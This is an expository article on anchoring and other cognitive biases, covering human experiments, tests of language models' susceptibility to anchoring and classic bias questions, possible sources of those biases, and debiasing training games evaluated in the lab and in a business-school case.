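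Some experiments on prices also show anchoring. In 2003 Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec asked 55 business students whether they would pay an amount equal to the last two digits of their social security number for a bottle of wine and other goods. Students with higher digits then named higher maximum prices for every product. Fudenberg, Levine and Maniadis later ran a similar experiment with 79 students and found no effect, but they rolled dice in front of the students to get the anchor and asked for selling prices. Ioannidis and Offerman also used dice and found no effect. Perhaps visible dice convince people that the number is irrelevant, although the switch from buying to selling could matter too.

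### Judges, doctors and car buyers

Anchoring would be more worrying in experts working in their own field than in a student guessing about Africa. In *Playing dice with criminal sentences* (2006), Birte Englich, Thomas Mussweiler and Fritz Strack asked German legal professionals to choose a sentence after reading about a criminal case and the sentence somebody had demanded. The participants moved towards the demand even when it came from an irrelevant source, when the experimenters told them it was random, and when they had set it themselves by throwing dice loaded to total 3 or 9. In Kahneman's later account, those who rolled a 3 would have sent a shoplifter to prison for 5 months on average, and those who rolled a 9 for 8 months, an anchoring index of 0.5.

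The general finding that anchors influence legal decisions has held up better than the finding about dice. Bystranowski, Janik and colleagues pooled 29 studies of numerical legal decisions, with 8,549 participants. The average effect was 0.58 standard deviations in studies with a control group and 0.91 in studies without one, though they saw signs of publication bias. They also found preliminary evidence that legal expertise and the relevance of the anchor change the size of the effect. A prosecutor's demand is relevant to the sentence, unlike a dice roll. Given what *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects* found about random numbers, there is good reason to believe that demands sway sentences, but less reason to believe that dice rolls would. The dice study also used hypothetical cases.

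Anchoring can change people's estimates without changing their decisions. Brewer, Chapman and colleagues (2007), in *The Influence of Irrelevant Anchors on the Judgments and Choices of Doctors and Patients*, found that irrelevant numbers had large effects on how likely doctors and patients thought an illness was, but none on the treatments they chose. Holding the doctors accountable for their judgments did not reduce the anchoring. One possible reason the treatments did not change is that the choice depends on a threshold. A doctor who treats whenever the risk exceeds 20% will treat at both 40% and 70%, so an anchor that moves her estimate from one to the other does not change her decision.

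There is less evidence from actual markets. In sales data on 1,477 cars, an incidental number had an effect of about 0.2 standard deviations, according to Replication Index, a blog on the reliability of psychological research. That is about a quarter of the average effect in the meta-analysis, but even a small percentage of a car's price can be a lot of money.

### Why estimates stay near the anchor

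Tversky and Kahneman attributed anchoring to insufficient adjustment, in which people start at the anchor, move towards a better answer, and stop too soon. They supported this with an experiment in which nobody supplied an anchor. High school students had five seconds to estimate a product. The median answer was 2,250 for 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 but only 512 for the same numbers in ascending order. The correct answer is 40,320. The students apparently multiplied the first few numbers and adjusted upwards, and the ascending sequence gave them a lower starting point.

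Mussweiler and Strack proposed selective retrieval instead. In the standard procedure described in the textbook chapter *Anchoring effect*, a participant might first say whether the mean winter temperature in Antarctica is higher or lower than −17 °C. Considering whether it could be −17 °C brings to mind facts that fit a relatively mild Antarctica, and these are still fresh when she gives her own estimate. The dice study favoured this explanation, because incriminating arguments came to mind more readily after a high demand than after a low one.

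Lee and Morewedge (2021) separate two things that the anchoring index combines. One is the range of values a person finds plausible, which they call noise, meaning one person's uncertainty rather than scatter between people. The other is how far she adjusts from the edge of that range toward its midpoint. If she thinks the African share could be anything from 20 to 60, an unbiased estimate would be the midpoint, 40. After a high anchor she starts from 60 and stops at 50, and after a low anchor she starts from 20 and stops at 30, so the gap is 20 points. A better-informed person whose range is 35 to 45, and who also adjusts halfway to the midpoint, would answer 42.5 and 37.5, a gap of 5. Both have the same bias by this measure, but the first person's anchoring effect is four times as large because she knows less.

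*A Metastudy on Anchoring Effect Moderators* tested the rival theories in a preregistered experiment with 1,968 people. Anchoring was stronger when participants had to keep something else in mind and when the anchors were more extreme. It was weaker when the anchors were less informative about the answer and among people who felt they knew more about the topic. The results fitted adjustment and noise better than selective retrieval. But if anchoring occurs because people stop adjusting too soon, hurrying them should make it worse, and four experiments with 898 participants did not confirm that it does. FORRT's *The Anchoring-and-Adjustment Heuristic*, an entry in an atlas of replications, lists two attempts to repeat a well-known study of adjustment from anchors that people generate themselves. One failed and the other had mixed results.

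### When it pays to stop adjusting

Lieder, Griffiths and colleagues proposed a resource-rational explanation for insufficient adjustment. In their model, a person starts at the anchor and makes a series of small random changes to the estimate, tending to keep those that fit what they know. Each change takes the same time but removes, on average, a fixed proportion of the remaining error, so later changes improve the estimate less. The best policy is to stop when the next change would improve the estimate too little to justify the time, and at that point the estimate is always still somewhat biased toward the anchor.

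Suppose a person with unlimited time to think would estimate the African share at 35%. Each adjustment closes 30% of the remaining distance on average, and she values the time it takes as much as 3.5 percentage points of accuracy.

| Adjustments made | Estimate from 10 | Gain from one more | Estimate from 65 | Gain from one more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.0 | 7.5 | 65.0 | 9.0 |
| 1 | 17.5 | 5.3 | 56.0 | 6.3 |
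| 2 | 22.8 | 3.7 | 49.7 | 4.4 |
| 3 | 26.4 | 2.6 | 45.3 | 3.1 |

From either anchor, she stops after three adjustments because a fourth is not worth making. Her estimates are 26.4 and 45.3, which gives an index of 0.34. The inputs were invented to reproduce the result of the wheel experiment, so the resemblance is not evidence for the model. The example is useful for showing how the estimates change with the inputs. If thinking takes half as much effort, she makes five adjustments, ends at 30.8 or 40.0, and has an index of 0.17. Doubling the value of accuracy has the same effect.

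The model therefore predicts more anchoring under mental load, as the metastudy found. It also predicts less anchoring when people are paid for accuracy, but the evidence for this is poor. Tversky and Kahneman saw no reduction, and the metastudy found that incentives had little or no effect. This could be because people set their stopping point by habit and don't recalculate it for each question. That explanation is plausible, but it makes the model harder to test. The model also explains why somebody who starts from a wheel's number stops early, but not why they start there when they know the number is random and would do better to start somewhere else.

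If a machine makes estimates by something like adjustment, its anchoring should fade as computation requires fewer resources.

### Random numbers in a prompt

An experimenter can anchor a language model by putting a number in its prompt. Jhang (2026), in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, did this with 50 factual questions. The anchors were the true answer multiplied by 1.5 and divided by 1.5, so a true value of 600 would give anchors of 900 and 400. Some prompts attributed the number to an unrelated random-number generator, and others attributed the same number to a reliable reference source. Because the average of a person's several guesses is often better than one guess, Jhang also compared asking for a single direct estimate with asking for five weighted estimates, which a program averaged.

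Since the quantities differed so much in size, Jhang computed the index from logarithms:

index = [ln(estimate after high anchor) − ln(estimate after low anchor)] / [ln(high anchor) − ln(low anchor)]

The table gives the average results with random anchors for two models that anyone can download. Its last column converts each index into a pair of estimates for a quantity of 600, assuming that high and low anchors shift estimates equally.

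| Model | Form of answer | Index | Equivalent estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Direct | 0.946 | 409 and 881 |
| Qwen3-8B | Five estimates | 0.338 | 523 and 688 |
| gpt-oss-120b | Direct | 0.039 | 591 and 610 |
| gpt-oss-120b | Five estimates | 0.197 | 554 and 650 |

Qwen3-8B, a small model run without written reasoning, nearly repeated a number that the prompt had labelled as random. Asking it for five estimates removed most of the effect, but the same request made the much larger gpt-oss-120b more prone to anchoring. A model writes all five estimates in one response, each with the earlier ones in context, so they lack the partial independence of guesses a person makes on different days, and there is no general reason to expect their errors to cancel.

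Two newer commercial models, GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, had small average anchoring indices when they answered directly. These figures come from one set of questions and are not confirmed effects. Jhang formally tested Claude Sonnet 5.5 and gpt-oss-120b for anchoring to random numbers and found no reliable effect, but did not formally test Qwen3-8B. GPT-6.1 Sol and both versions of Gemini 3.8 Flash were excluded from the formal tests because they could already answer too many of the questions correctly.

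### Why studies of stronger models disagree

Jhang took 30 questions from SynAnchors, a set that Huang and colleagues built for *Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data* (2025). Huang and colleagues found that larger models anchored less than smaller ones and that reasoning models anchored least. They put the human anchoring index at 0.4 to 0.6 and reported that most models did no better, and that even the reasoning models showed some anchoring. Takenami and colleagues, whose work Jhang summarises, also found less anchoring in reasoning models, in simulated price negotiations. Lou and Sun found the opposite pattern among GPT models, where the stronger ones kept anchoring even when the prompt told them to reason step by step or to ignore the anchor.

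A "stronger" model can mean one that is larger, newer, or reasons more before it answers, and these differences may not have the same effect. Qwen3 was one of the reasoning models that did best in the SynAnchors study, whereas a small Qwen3 with its reasoning switched off did worst in Jhang's. This fits the idea that anchoring comes partly from too little computation, although the two studies also used different prompts and indices. Lou and Sun's result fits that idea less well, since step-by-step reasoning should have helped their models too.

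Much of the apparent improvement could come from models knowing the answers. A model that remembers the height of Everest doesn't need to estimate it, and stronger models remember more. They may seem immune to anchoring when asked about facts but still anchor when estimating next year's sales or the price of a used car, which nobody can look up. Jhang's screening dealt with this by keeping models that knew too much out of the formal tests, so those tests don't show how these models would behave when they are unsure.

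*Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (2026) cites work by Owusu and Feldman, who found that models can resist an anchor when they are confident but wrong, while models with low confidence give way even when their answers are accurate. Anchoring also depended on post-training, the stages that follow training on text prediction. If those stages make a model more confident, it will anchor less even if its answers are no more accurate. Two equally capable models from different companies could therefore differ quite a lot in how much they anchor.

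Whether a study detects anchoring also depends on how it measures a model's answers. Suppose an anchor lowers the probability of a model's most probable answer from 70% to 55%. That answer is still the most probable, so an experimenter who records only the top answer will get an index of 0, even though the anchor had a substantial effect. *Anchors in the Machine* (2025) instead examined the probabilities that six open models assigned to possible answers, and altered the classic questions and anchors in case the models had memorised them. Most of the effects were in the expected direction, but their size varied widely between models.

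Other researchers have looked for the effect inside the network. In activation patching, they run a model on two prompts, copy some of its internal values from one run into the other, and see whether the answer changes. A 2026 study by Huang and colleagues found anchoring effects in relatively shallow layers, which do the early part of the computation. An effect this early looks more like the number affecting how the model reads the question than like the model stopping a search too soon. That would be closer to selective retrieval than to adjustment, though either process could conceivably produce effects in those layers.

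### When moving towards the number is right

Numbers in a prompt are often there for a reason. Suppose Ruth asks a model to price a roof and mentions that another builder quoted £140,000. Without the quote, the model would say £100,000, with a standard error of £20,000. If the builder's quotes typically miss by £20,000 as well, the two figures deserve equal weight and the best estimate is £120,000. In general, the share of the distance that an estimate should move towards the number is

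w = σ² / (σ² + τ²)

where σ is the model's own standard error and τ is the source's, assuming that both errors follow a bell curve and are independent. If quotes typically miss by £40,000, w is 0.2 and the best estimate is £108,000. If the number is random, τ is in effect infinite and the estimate should not move. A model that already knows the cost has a σ of zero and should ignore even a good source.

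By this standard an ideal estimator has an anchoring index of w, so the same index can be right in one setting and wrong in another. This is why Jhang gave each number two different labels. The better measure of error is whether a model moves towards a number from a reliable source when it is unsure and ignores a random one. When a number is labelled as random, the right index is 0, so Qwen3-8B's 0.946 is clearly an error. The right index is harder to judge for a hint with no label or an opening offer in a negotiation. A seller's first price carries some information about what she will accept, but she may have inflated it because she expects the buyer to anchor on it.

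The same defence applies to people, who may assume that an experimenter would not mention a number without a reason. Chapman and Johnson checked this by asking participants in an experiment with social security numbers, and about 34% said they had thought the anchor was informative. If the defence were right, the link between anchor and answer would have been stronger in that group than among the rest, but it was about four times weaker. A further defence applies to language models, which learn from text in which a number just before a question usually has something to do with the answer, so leaning towards the number helps them predict such text. But it is a fault to lean towards a number that the prompt plainly labels as random.

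Even a justified shift can lead to an error later. Suppose a school has a model mark essays as a check on its teachers and includes the teacher's mark in the prompt. The teacher gives an essay 80. The model would have given it 60 on its own, but sensibly gives 70, halfway between the two. If the school then averages the two marks, it gets 75 instead of 70, because it has counted the teacher's opinion twice.

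## Classic bias tests given to successive language models

A model that resists anchoring may still fail in other ways, so researchers test models on many classic bias questions. In 2022, Binz and Schulz found several human-like errors in GPT-3. A year later, Hagendorff and two colleagues reported that errors of intuition seen in earlier GPT models were weaker or absent in ChatGPT. Later studies compare many models at once, so they can track how bias changes between generations.

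### Sixteen questions for twelve models

In the working paper *Behavioral Economics of AI*, Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) put sixteen questions to twelve models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. They tested a large recent model, a smaller recent one and an older one from each company. Ten questions test beliefs, such as judgments of probability, and six test preferences, such as the choice between a gamble and a sure sum. Each model answered each question 100 times. The researchers classed an answer as rational if it followed from expected utility theory and the laws of probability, as human-like if it matched the error most people make, and as "other" if it did neither.

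One of the preference questions comes from Kahneman and Tversky's 1979 work. You receive $1,000, then choose between another $500 for certain and a coin toss that gives you either another $1,000 or nothing. Separately, you receive $2,000, then choose between losing $500 for certain and a coin toss that loses you either $1,000 or nothing.

| | Final sum with the sure option | Final sum with the coin toss |
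|---|---|---|
| Start with $1,000 | $1,500 | $1,000 or $2,000 |
| Start with $2,000 | $1,500 | $1,000 or $2,000 |

Most people take the sure gain but gamble to avoid the sure loss, even though the final sums are the same in both rows. GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro did this in all 100 answers. Llama 3 70B always took the sure option in both cases.

One of the belief questions describes a town with two hospitals, where about 45 babies are born each day in the larger and about 15 in the smaller. It asks which hospital records more days in a year on which over 60% of the babies are boys. The answer is the smaller one, with about 55 such days a year against 25, because the share of boys strays further from the average in small samples. Most people say the numbers are about the same. Llama 3 70B answered correctly 88% of the time, and the other three large models always did.

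The table counts the questions on which a clear majority of a model's answers fell into one class.

| Large model | Preferences: rational (of 6) | Preferences: human-like (of 6) | Beliefs: rational (of 10) | Beliefs: human-like (of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 3 | 3 | 8 | 1 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 0 | 4 | 8 | 0 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0 | 5 | 10 | 0 |
| Llama 3 70B | 2 | 3 | 5 | 5 |

Progress seems to have made models more rational on belief questions but less rational on preference questions. The large recent models were 41 percentage points more likely than their predecessors to answer a belief question rationally, but 23 points less likely to do so on a preference question. Compared with their smaller versions, they were 24 points more likely to answer rationally on belief and 33 points less likely on preference. The comparison by size is less reliable because it treats GPT-4o as the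 small version of GPT-4, although OpenAI has not published GPT-4o's size and GPT-4o scores higher than GPT-4 on a standard test of knowledge.

The results on beliefs fit Sotala's idea that limited computing power causes some human error, but the results on preferences do not, at least if the human-like answers really are mistakes.

### Ties that look like biases

Some of these apparent biases may not be errors. In the $500 question, the coin toss is worth $1,500 on average, the same as the sure option. An agent that cares only about its average winnings is therefore indifferent between the two options in both versions of the question, and loses nothing by letting the wording decide.

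The same problem affects a question about two urns. One holds 50 red and 50 black balls, and the other holds 100 red and black balls in an unknown mixture. People prefer to bet on the known urn whether they need a red ball or a black one, and all four large models chose it both times in every answer. Strictly preferring it both times would be incoherent, because red and black can't both have less than an even chance in the unknown urn. But a model that gives each colour an even chance in both urns is indifferent, and can choose the known urn twice without contradiction. The answer form had no option for indifference. Adding a dollar to the prize for the unknown urn would have helped distinguish the two cases, since an indifferent model would then switch.

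Some models' answers to a question about timing are harder to excuse. Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro always chose $100 today over $110 tomorrow, but $110 in 31 days over $100 in 30 days. An agent with those preferences will reverse its own plan when day 30 arrives. Llama 3 70B showed this pattern in 93% of its answers, and GPT-4 never did.

Bini and colleagues also showed models the price charts of 1,000 stocks and asked how much of a fixed sum they would invest in each. People invest more when the most eye-catching days on a chart are good ones. In the small GPT and Gemini models, this visual salience went with slightly lower investment, and in the large ones the link was still negative but weaker. It turned positive only for Claude. The paper reports that larger models depended more on visual salience, as people do, but this claim is stronger than its estimates support.

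The study tested no new human participants and compared the models only with the majority answer from earlier experiments. It can therefore show that a model makes the usual human error, but not whether the model does so more often than people.

### Questions that a model has already read

All four large models answered the Linda problem correctly every time. The prompt used the original description of Linda almost word for word. Textbooks and articles have repeated the problem and its answer for decades, so a model could pass by recalling the answer. Researchers call it contamination when the training data contains the test.

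A small change to the options would help to expose a model that has merely learned to choose the plain bank teller. A tester could ask whether Linda is more likely to be a bank teller, or to be *either* a bank teller *or* an active feminist. Everyone who fits the first description also fits the second, so the second cannot be less probable, and the model would be wrong to choose the first.

Contamination might even explain the split between beliefs and preferences. Texts about Linda usually say which answer is wrong, while texts about the $500 question are more likely to report only what most people choose. A model trained on both would tend to answer belief questions correctly and preference questions as people do. Nobody has tested this explanation, but one result fits it. When Bini and colleagues gave models a summary of Kahneman and Tversky's findings and told them to avoid the mistakes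 it described, rational answers to the related questions fell by 29 points and human-like answers rose by 20.

The same paper also tested the models on a forecasting task with newly generated data, so they could not have succeeded by remembering the answers. The models saw a chart of 40 values and had to predict the next ones. Each value was a fraction ρ of the one before it, plus a random shock. If ρ is 0.2 and the latest value is 50, the best forecast of the next value is 10. People overestimate how much of the latest value will carry over, and might say 25. GPT-4o, Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 1.5 Flash made the same mistake, but larger models in the same families used a fraction close to the correct one.

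This is the paper's best evidence that the larger models' accuracy was real, but that accuracy had limits. Like people, the larger models overestimated persistence when forecasting five steps ahead. Telling them what kind of formula had produced the data made their one-step forecasts worse, though it had made no difference to people's forecasts.

### Causes with meaningless names

Removing a problem's familiar content also reduces the role of memory. In *Do LLMs Share Human-Like Biases?*, Dettki, Wu and Rehder (2026) compared more than 20 models with 48 New York University students on 11 questions about cause and effect. In every question, two independent causes can each produce the same effect, and the answer is a probability from 0 to 100.

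Suppose a ceiling is damp, and either a blocked gutter or a cracked tile could be the cause. Finding that the tile is sound makes a blocked gutter more likely, while finding that it is cracked makes a blocked gutter less likely, because the crack already explains the damp. Psychologists call this explaining away, and people do little of it. The students' estimates for the two cases differed by about 10 points on average, and most models' by much more. Unlike most of the models, people also tend to treat one cause as a sign of the other, even when they know nothing about the effect and the instructions say that the causes are independent.

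Dettki and colleagues described both people and models with one formula. The probability of the effect when k of the two causes are present, if both are equally strong, is

P = 1 − (1 − b)(1 − m)ᵏ

where m is the strength of each cause and b is the chance that something unmentioned produces the effect. The table applies it to the damp ceiling, assuming that each cause has a 20% chance of being present beforehand.

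| b | m | Gutter blocked, if the tile is sound | Gutter blocked, if the tile is cracked | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.8 | 67.2% | 22.7% | 44.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 27.3% | 22.6% | 4.7 |

Somebody who thinks that ceilings often get damp for other reasons should therefore do very little explaining away. The students gave more weight to unmentioned causes than most models did, and the questions never said whether to ignore them. So part of this human "bias" could be a sensible reading of an incomplete story, though that does not justify treating independent causes as linked. The models' stricter reading could mislead them in real situations, where unmentioned causes are common.

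In some versions the researchers replaced the names of the causes with random strings such as "u8jzPde0Ig", and in others they added irrelevant sentences. Gemini 2.5 Pro reasoned in nearly the same way throughout, which suggests that it was not relying on familiar stories. Smaller and older models were less consistent, although asking them to reason step by step often helped. With irrelevant text in the prompt, models linked the two causes more often, but still less than people did without it. The students saw only the original stories, so there are no human results for the harder versions. Random names also leave the structure of the problem visible, and a model's training data may well have included textbook problems with that structure.

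### Prompts that help and prompts that backfire

If a model has the knowledge to avoid a bias, a reminder might be enough. Bini and colleagues told models to think of themselves as rational investors who use expected utility. This raised the share of rational answers by about 4 points on preference questions and 3 on belief questions, though the gain on beliefs could be due to chance. Telling them to think of themselves as ordinary retail investors lowered the share on preference questions by about 4 points. Adding a four-step procedure for calculating expected utility to the rational-investor prompt brought no further improvement.

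The answer format may be part of the cause. The models had to give their choice first and then explain it in under 50 words. A language model writes in order, so unless it reasons before answering, any calculation in the explanation comes too late to affect the choice.

Warnings also work better for some biases than for others. *CogBias* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B. Debiasing prompts made the models' answers to opinion questions much less dependent on the order of the options, a gain of 40.5 points on a 100-point scale. Similar prompts lowered accuracy by 4.4 points on tests of judgment biases such as anchoring and sunk costs. Perhaps this is because a model can follow a warning about order by ignoring the order, while a warning about a mental shortcut doesn't supply the right answer.

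### Whether longer reasoning reduces bias

The twelve models in the *Behavioral Economics of AI* experiments were all more than two years old by October 2026, and none was a reasoning model. Anthropic had since moved from Claude 3 to Claude Sonnet 5.5, which Jhang tested for anchoring. A trend across two old generations is a poor guide to how current models behave, especially if they reason at length before answering.

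Kraishan (2026), in *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, tested newer models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5, though these too date from 2025. Seven models from four families made 30 workplace decisions, five for each of six biases. The biases were anchoring, framing, loss aversion, confirmation bias, availability (judging how common something is by how easily examples come to mind) and escalation of commitment (putting more into a failing project because of what one has already spent). Each decision had a plain version and a version containing the feature that biases people. With the answers on a scale of n options, the score is

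s = k(μ₁ − μ₀) / (n − 1)

where μ₀ and μ₁ are the average answers to the plain and altered versions, and k is 1 or −1, so that a positive score always means a shift in the human direction. If an anchor moves the average answer from 5 to 7 on an 11-point scale in the direction of the anchor, the score is 0.2.

Kraishan set limits of up to 8,192 tokens, or word fragments, on the models' reasoning, but these limits poorly predicted how much the models reasoned. Claude Haiku 4.5 averaged between 437 and 620 tokens with reasoning on, while GPT-5.1 used about 117 at every setting. Reasoning could not be switched off in DeepSeek-R1 and the reasoning version of Qwen3, and both often exceeded the lowest limit. Kraishan therefore compared bias with the number of tokens each model actually used.

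More reasoning did not reliably reduce bias in any model. The reasoning models' answers shifted slightly more than their non-reasoning counterparts' did, by 0.031 on average, which could easily be chance. For Claude and GPT-5.1, the comparison isolates the effect of reasoning unusually well, because reasoning was switched on or off in what Kraishan treats as the same underlying model. The SynAnchors study, which found less anchoring in reasoning models, compared models that also differed in other ways.

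Anchoring averaged 0.163 and was in the same direction as in people in all seven models. If it came only from too little computation, it should have shrunk with more reasoning, but it didn't. Asking models to restate every number in the prompt reduced anchoring on all five anchoring questions, but only by 0.015 on average. With so few questions, the reduction fell just short of statistical significance.

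The framing effect ran opposite to the one seen in people, with an average score of −0.336. Loss aversion had a larger negative average, −0.586, but results varied too much across its five questions to establish a general reversal. Kraishan counts a shift in either direction as a bias, reasoning that the altered feature shouldn't affect the answer. But Kraishan also suggests that an agent maximising its average winnings would give the same loss-aversion answers. If so, those answers aren't errors, and a large score doesn't necessarily mean bad judgment.

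These results cover modest amounts of reasoning, averaging at most about 3,400 tokens on any one question, and don't rule out a benefit from much more. They partly agree with results from a larger set of tests. Knipper and colleagues (2025), in *The Bias is in the Details*, wrote 220 decision scenarios for eight biases, and models gave biased answers between 17.8% and 57.3% of the time. According to Kraishan's summary of that work, two reasoning models resisted framing better than the others but gained little on the other biases. Greater size reduced bias in only about 40% of cases, so the clear effect of size on the sixteen classic questions may not extend to other tests.

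### Where a model's biases come from

*Large Language Model Reasoning Failures*, a survey by Song, Han and Goodman (2026), lists three sources of cognitive bias in language models: errors in the human writing that a model learns from, raters who reward answers that share their biases, and a network design that favours some answers whatever the model reads.

In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak and colleagues (2025) tried to separate the effect of the original training on text from that of later training on sample answers. They swapped the sets of sample answers between models. If biases come from the sample answers, base model A trained on answer set 1 should resemble base model B trained on set 1. If they come from the original training, it should resemble A trained on set 2. Models with the same base had more similar biases than models that shared only their sample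 answers, which fits the second pattern better.

Training on instructions still matters, since an earlier study by Itzhak and others found that it can introduce biases that the base model lacked. The swap also doesn't show that human writing causes the biases, because two base models can differ in design and size as well as in their training text. Isolating the effect of the text would require training the same network on two different collections of writing.

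The evidence about the effect of human ratings is weaker. Bini and colleagues conjecture that training on these ratings made advanced models' preferences more human-like, but all twelve of their models had such training, so they had nothing to compare them with. Kraishan suggests almost the reverse, that heavy training on human preferences may have pushed models past neutrality to the opposite of human bias. Both could be true of different models, but because the same training is used to explain opposite results, neither explanation is established until someone measures the same model before and after it.

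Sensitivity to order most likely comes from the models' architecture. Most language models process each word using earlier words but not later ones. When a prompt lists two options, the model processes the second with information about the first, but the first without information about the second. This imbalance exists even if the training text contains no bias.

The order of options can strongly affect a model's answers. On opinion questions, the three models in *CogBias* chose the first option between 77% and 79% of the time, against 36.8% expected by chance. When models compared two items, the order of the items changed the choice in 30% of cases for GPT-4o-mini and 66% for Qwen2.5. Huang and colleagues attribute the preference for first options to later training, not to architecture. People answering surveys are sensitive to order too, so models could also have learned the preference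 from human text. Whichever explanation is right, an experimenter can cancel much of the effect by asking each question in both orders.

The same researchers found patterns of activity inside Llama and Qwen that accompanied biased answers. Adjusting these patterns while the models ran cut biased answers by 26% to 32%, although correcting Qwen's judgment biases lowered its scores on other tests by up to 19 points. This shows that developers can reduce some biases by adjusting a model's internal activity, but not how those biases arose.

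An earlier message in a conversation can change a model's bias score, even if the message is neutral. Weerasekara, Kamarthi and Isaacs (2026), in *Conditional Cognitive Biases in LLMs*, gave eight models the same scenarios with and without an earlier, neutral message from the user. The message raised the average bias score in seven models, for example from 0.350 to 0.436 in Llama 3.1 8B, but lowered it from 0.393 to 0.293 in Claude 3.5 Haiku. These averages ignore the direction of each shift, so they mix bias with noise. Even so, a score from a single isolated prompt is a poor guide to what the model will do halfway through a conversation.

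## Training games against bias, and whether the effect reaches real decisions

Warning a language model about judgment biases can make its answers worse, and warnings have worked poorly on people too. Debiasing is any training, aid or change of procedure meant to reduce a bias, and early debiasing training achieved little. In 1982 the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff listed four things a trainer can do: warn people that a bias exists, tell them which way it skews judgment, give them feedback on their own answers, and coach them at length. Most training included only the first two.

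American intelligence agencies had a practical reason to train analysts against bias. In 2005 a commission reported to the US president that analysts convinced Iraq had weapons programmes had tended to disregard evidence to the contrary. IARPA, which funds research for the agencies, later paid for Sirius, a programme to develop training games against six biases. IARPA thought these biases affected every kind of intelligence analysis.

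### A detective game

Morewedge, Yoon and colleagues (2015), in *Debiasing Decisions*, tested two of these games. In *Missing: The Pursuit of Terry Hughes*, the player looks for a missing neighbour and clears her of a crime. The game targets three biases:

- Confirmation bias: looking for evidence, and reading it, in ways that favour what one already believes.
- The fundamental attribution error: explaining what somebody does by their character when their situation would explain it.
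- The bias blind spot: thinking oneself less biased than other people.

A sequel covers anchoring, the assumption that other people think and feel as one does, and the tendency to judge how probable something is by how typical it looks, as people do in the Linda problem.

The player makes decisions on thin evidence during the story. At the end of each of the three levels, experts explain the biases, the game shows the player how biased her decisions were, and she works through practice problems with immediate feedback. *Debiasing Training Improves Decision Making in the Field* (Sellier, Scopelliti and Morewedge, 2019) describes an exercise about a cake that turned out well although the cook had used margarine, honey and brown flour instead of the usual ingredients. The better way to test whether the honey was responsible is to bake a cake with sugar and keep the margarine and brown flour,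 because only that cake could show that the honey made no difference. The tempting test is to bake another cake with honey.

Morewedge and colleagues randomly assigned people to play a game for about an hour or watch a half-hour video. The video explained the same biases and suggested remedies, but gave no practice or feedback. The participants were people recruited in Pittsburgh, not analysts, and were mostly in their twenties with some college education. They earned $30 for the laboratory session and another $30 for an online follow-up. They took a test before training, immediately afterwards, and again 8 weeks later in the first experiment or 12 weeks later in the second, with different but equivalent questions each time.

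| Training | People tested at once | Fall in bias at once | Fall in bias at follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| First game | 160 | 46% | 35% |
| First video | 83 | 19% | 20% |
| Second game | 156 | 32% | 24% |
| Second video | 82 | 26% | 19% |

These are large effects for an hour of training, but neither experiment had an untrained group. Scores might have fallen anyway, because people had met such questions before or had worked out what the researchers hoped to see. The gap between game and video is probably due to the training, though, because people were randomly assigned to one or the other and took the same tests, so these influences should have affected both groups about equally. At follow-up, that gap was 15 percentage points in the first experiment but only 4 in the second, where it narrowly missed statistical significance. For anchoring, the game was no better than the video at any point.

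Without a control group, it is also hard to tell whether players learned something general. The first game taught three of the six kinds of confirmation-bias question on the test. Immediately after playing, people had improved by 0.78 standard deviations on the kinds it taught and 0.79 on the kinds it didn't. Two months later, the improvements were 0.24 and 0.65. Players may have learned a habit of mind that they could apply anywhere, but similar gains on untaught questions would also appear if retaking the test lowered bias scores by itself. Nearly three in ten of the people recruited are also missing from the follow-up results, and those who stayed may have been more motivated.

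Morewedge and colleagues also tested whether people could recognise the biases in descriptions of other people's behaviour, which turned out to be a different skill from avoiding them. People who watched the training videos did better on this test than people who played the games. After the first experiment's training, viewers averaged 69 out of 100 and players 59, although the players' own bias had fallen much further.

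### Why intelligence helps so little

Sotala was encouraged by Stanovich and West's finding that more intelligent people are less prone to some biases. In 2012 the two psychologists, with Russell Meserve, published a less encouraging result about the bias blind spot. They described several classic biases to participants and asked how prone they and other people were to each. Participants generally rated themselves as less biased than others, and this blind spot was as large or slightly larger in those with higher cognitive ability. Participants without a blind spot were no better at avoiding the biases.

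One likely reason is that people judge their own bias by introspection. An anchored estimate feels like any other estimate, so even a clever person who looks inward finds nothing wrong. We judge other people by their answers, where the bias shows. A clever person also has good reason to think she does better than most people at most mental tasks. She can reasonably assume that she is less prone to biases too, but for many biases she isn't.

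Intelligence and expertise help most once people have noticed what kind of problem they face. Morewedge and colleagues mention doctors whose choice of treatment, like their patients', depends on whether they read survival rates or death rates. Any doctor can subtract either rate from 100 to get the other, but nothing in the question prompts them to. Expertise in one subject also may not carry over to others. Weather forecasters are well calibrated about rain, meaning that it rains on about 70% of the days to which they give a 70% chance, but they are overconfident about general knowledge.

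The blind spot also makes people poor judges of whether they need training. To counter this, *Missing* has players rate their own bias and then shows them their results.

### The racing case

Kahneman doubted that training would change decisions outside the laboratory, where nothing reminds people to watch for bias. Sellier and colleagues tested this with graduate business students at HEC Paris. The school offered free sessions of the first game, and nearly everyone signed up. In one of their ordinary classes, the students also had to solve a business case about a motor-racing team. They had no advance notice of the case and were not told that it was connected to the game. The researchers compared students who had already played the game with those who had not.

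The case is modelled on the decision to launch the space shuttle *Challenger*. The team's engine has failed in several races, and the student must decide whether to race today or withdraw at a considerable cost. The story and the payoffs favour racing if failure is unlikely. One graph shows the temperature at each race in which the engine failed, with no clear pattern. A second graph, drawn to a different scale, shows the races without a failure. A student must compare the two to see that the engine is almost certain to fail at today's low temperature.

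Of the 108 untrained students, 72.2% chose to race, against 58.8% of the 182 trained students. The difference of 13.4 percentage points is 19% of the untrained rate. *Debiasing Training Improves Decision Making in the Field* originally reported a 29% reduction, but its abstract on the Association for Psychological Science website now gives 19%, which fits the data. Most trained students still made the wrong choice. The estimate is imprecise. If 72% is the right figure for untrained students, the confidence interval allows a figure from about 46% to 70% for trained students.

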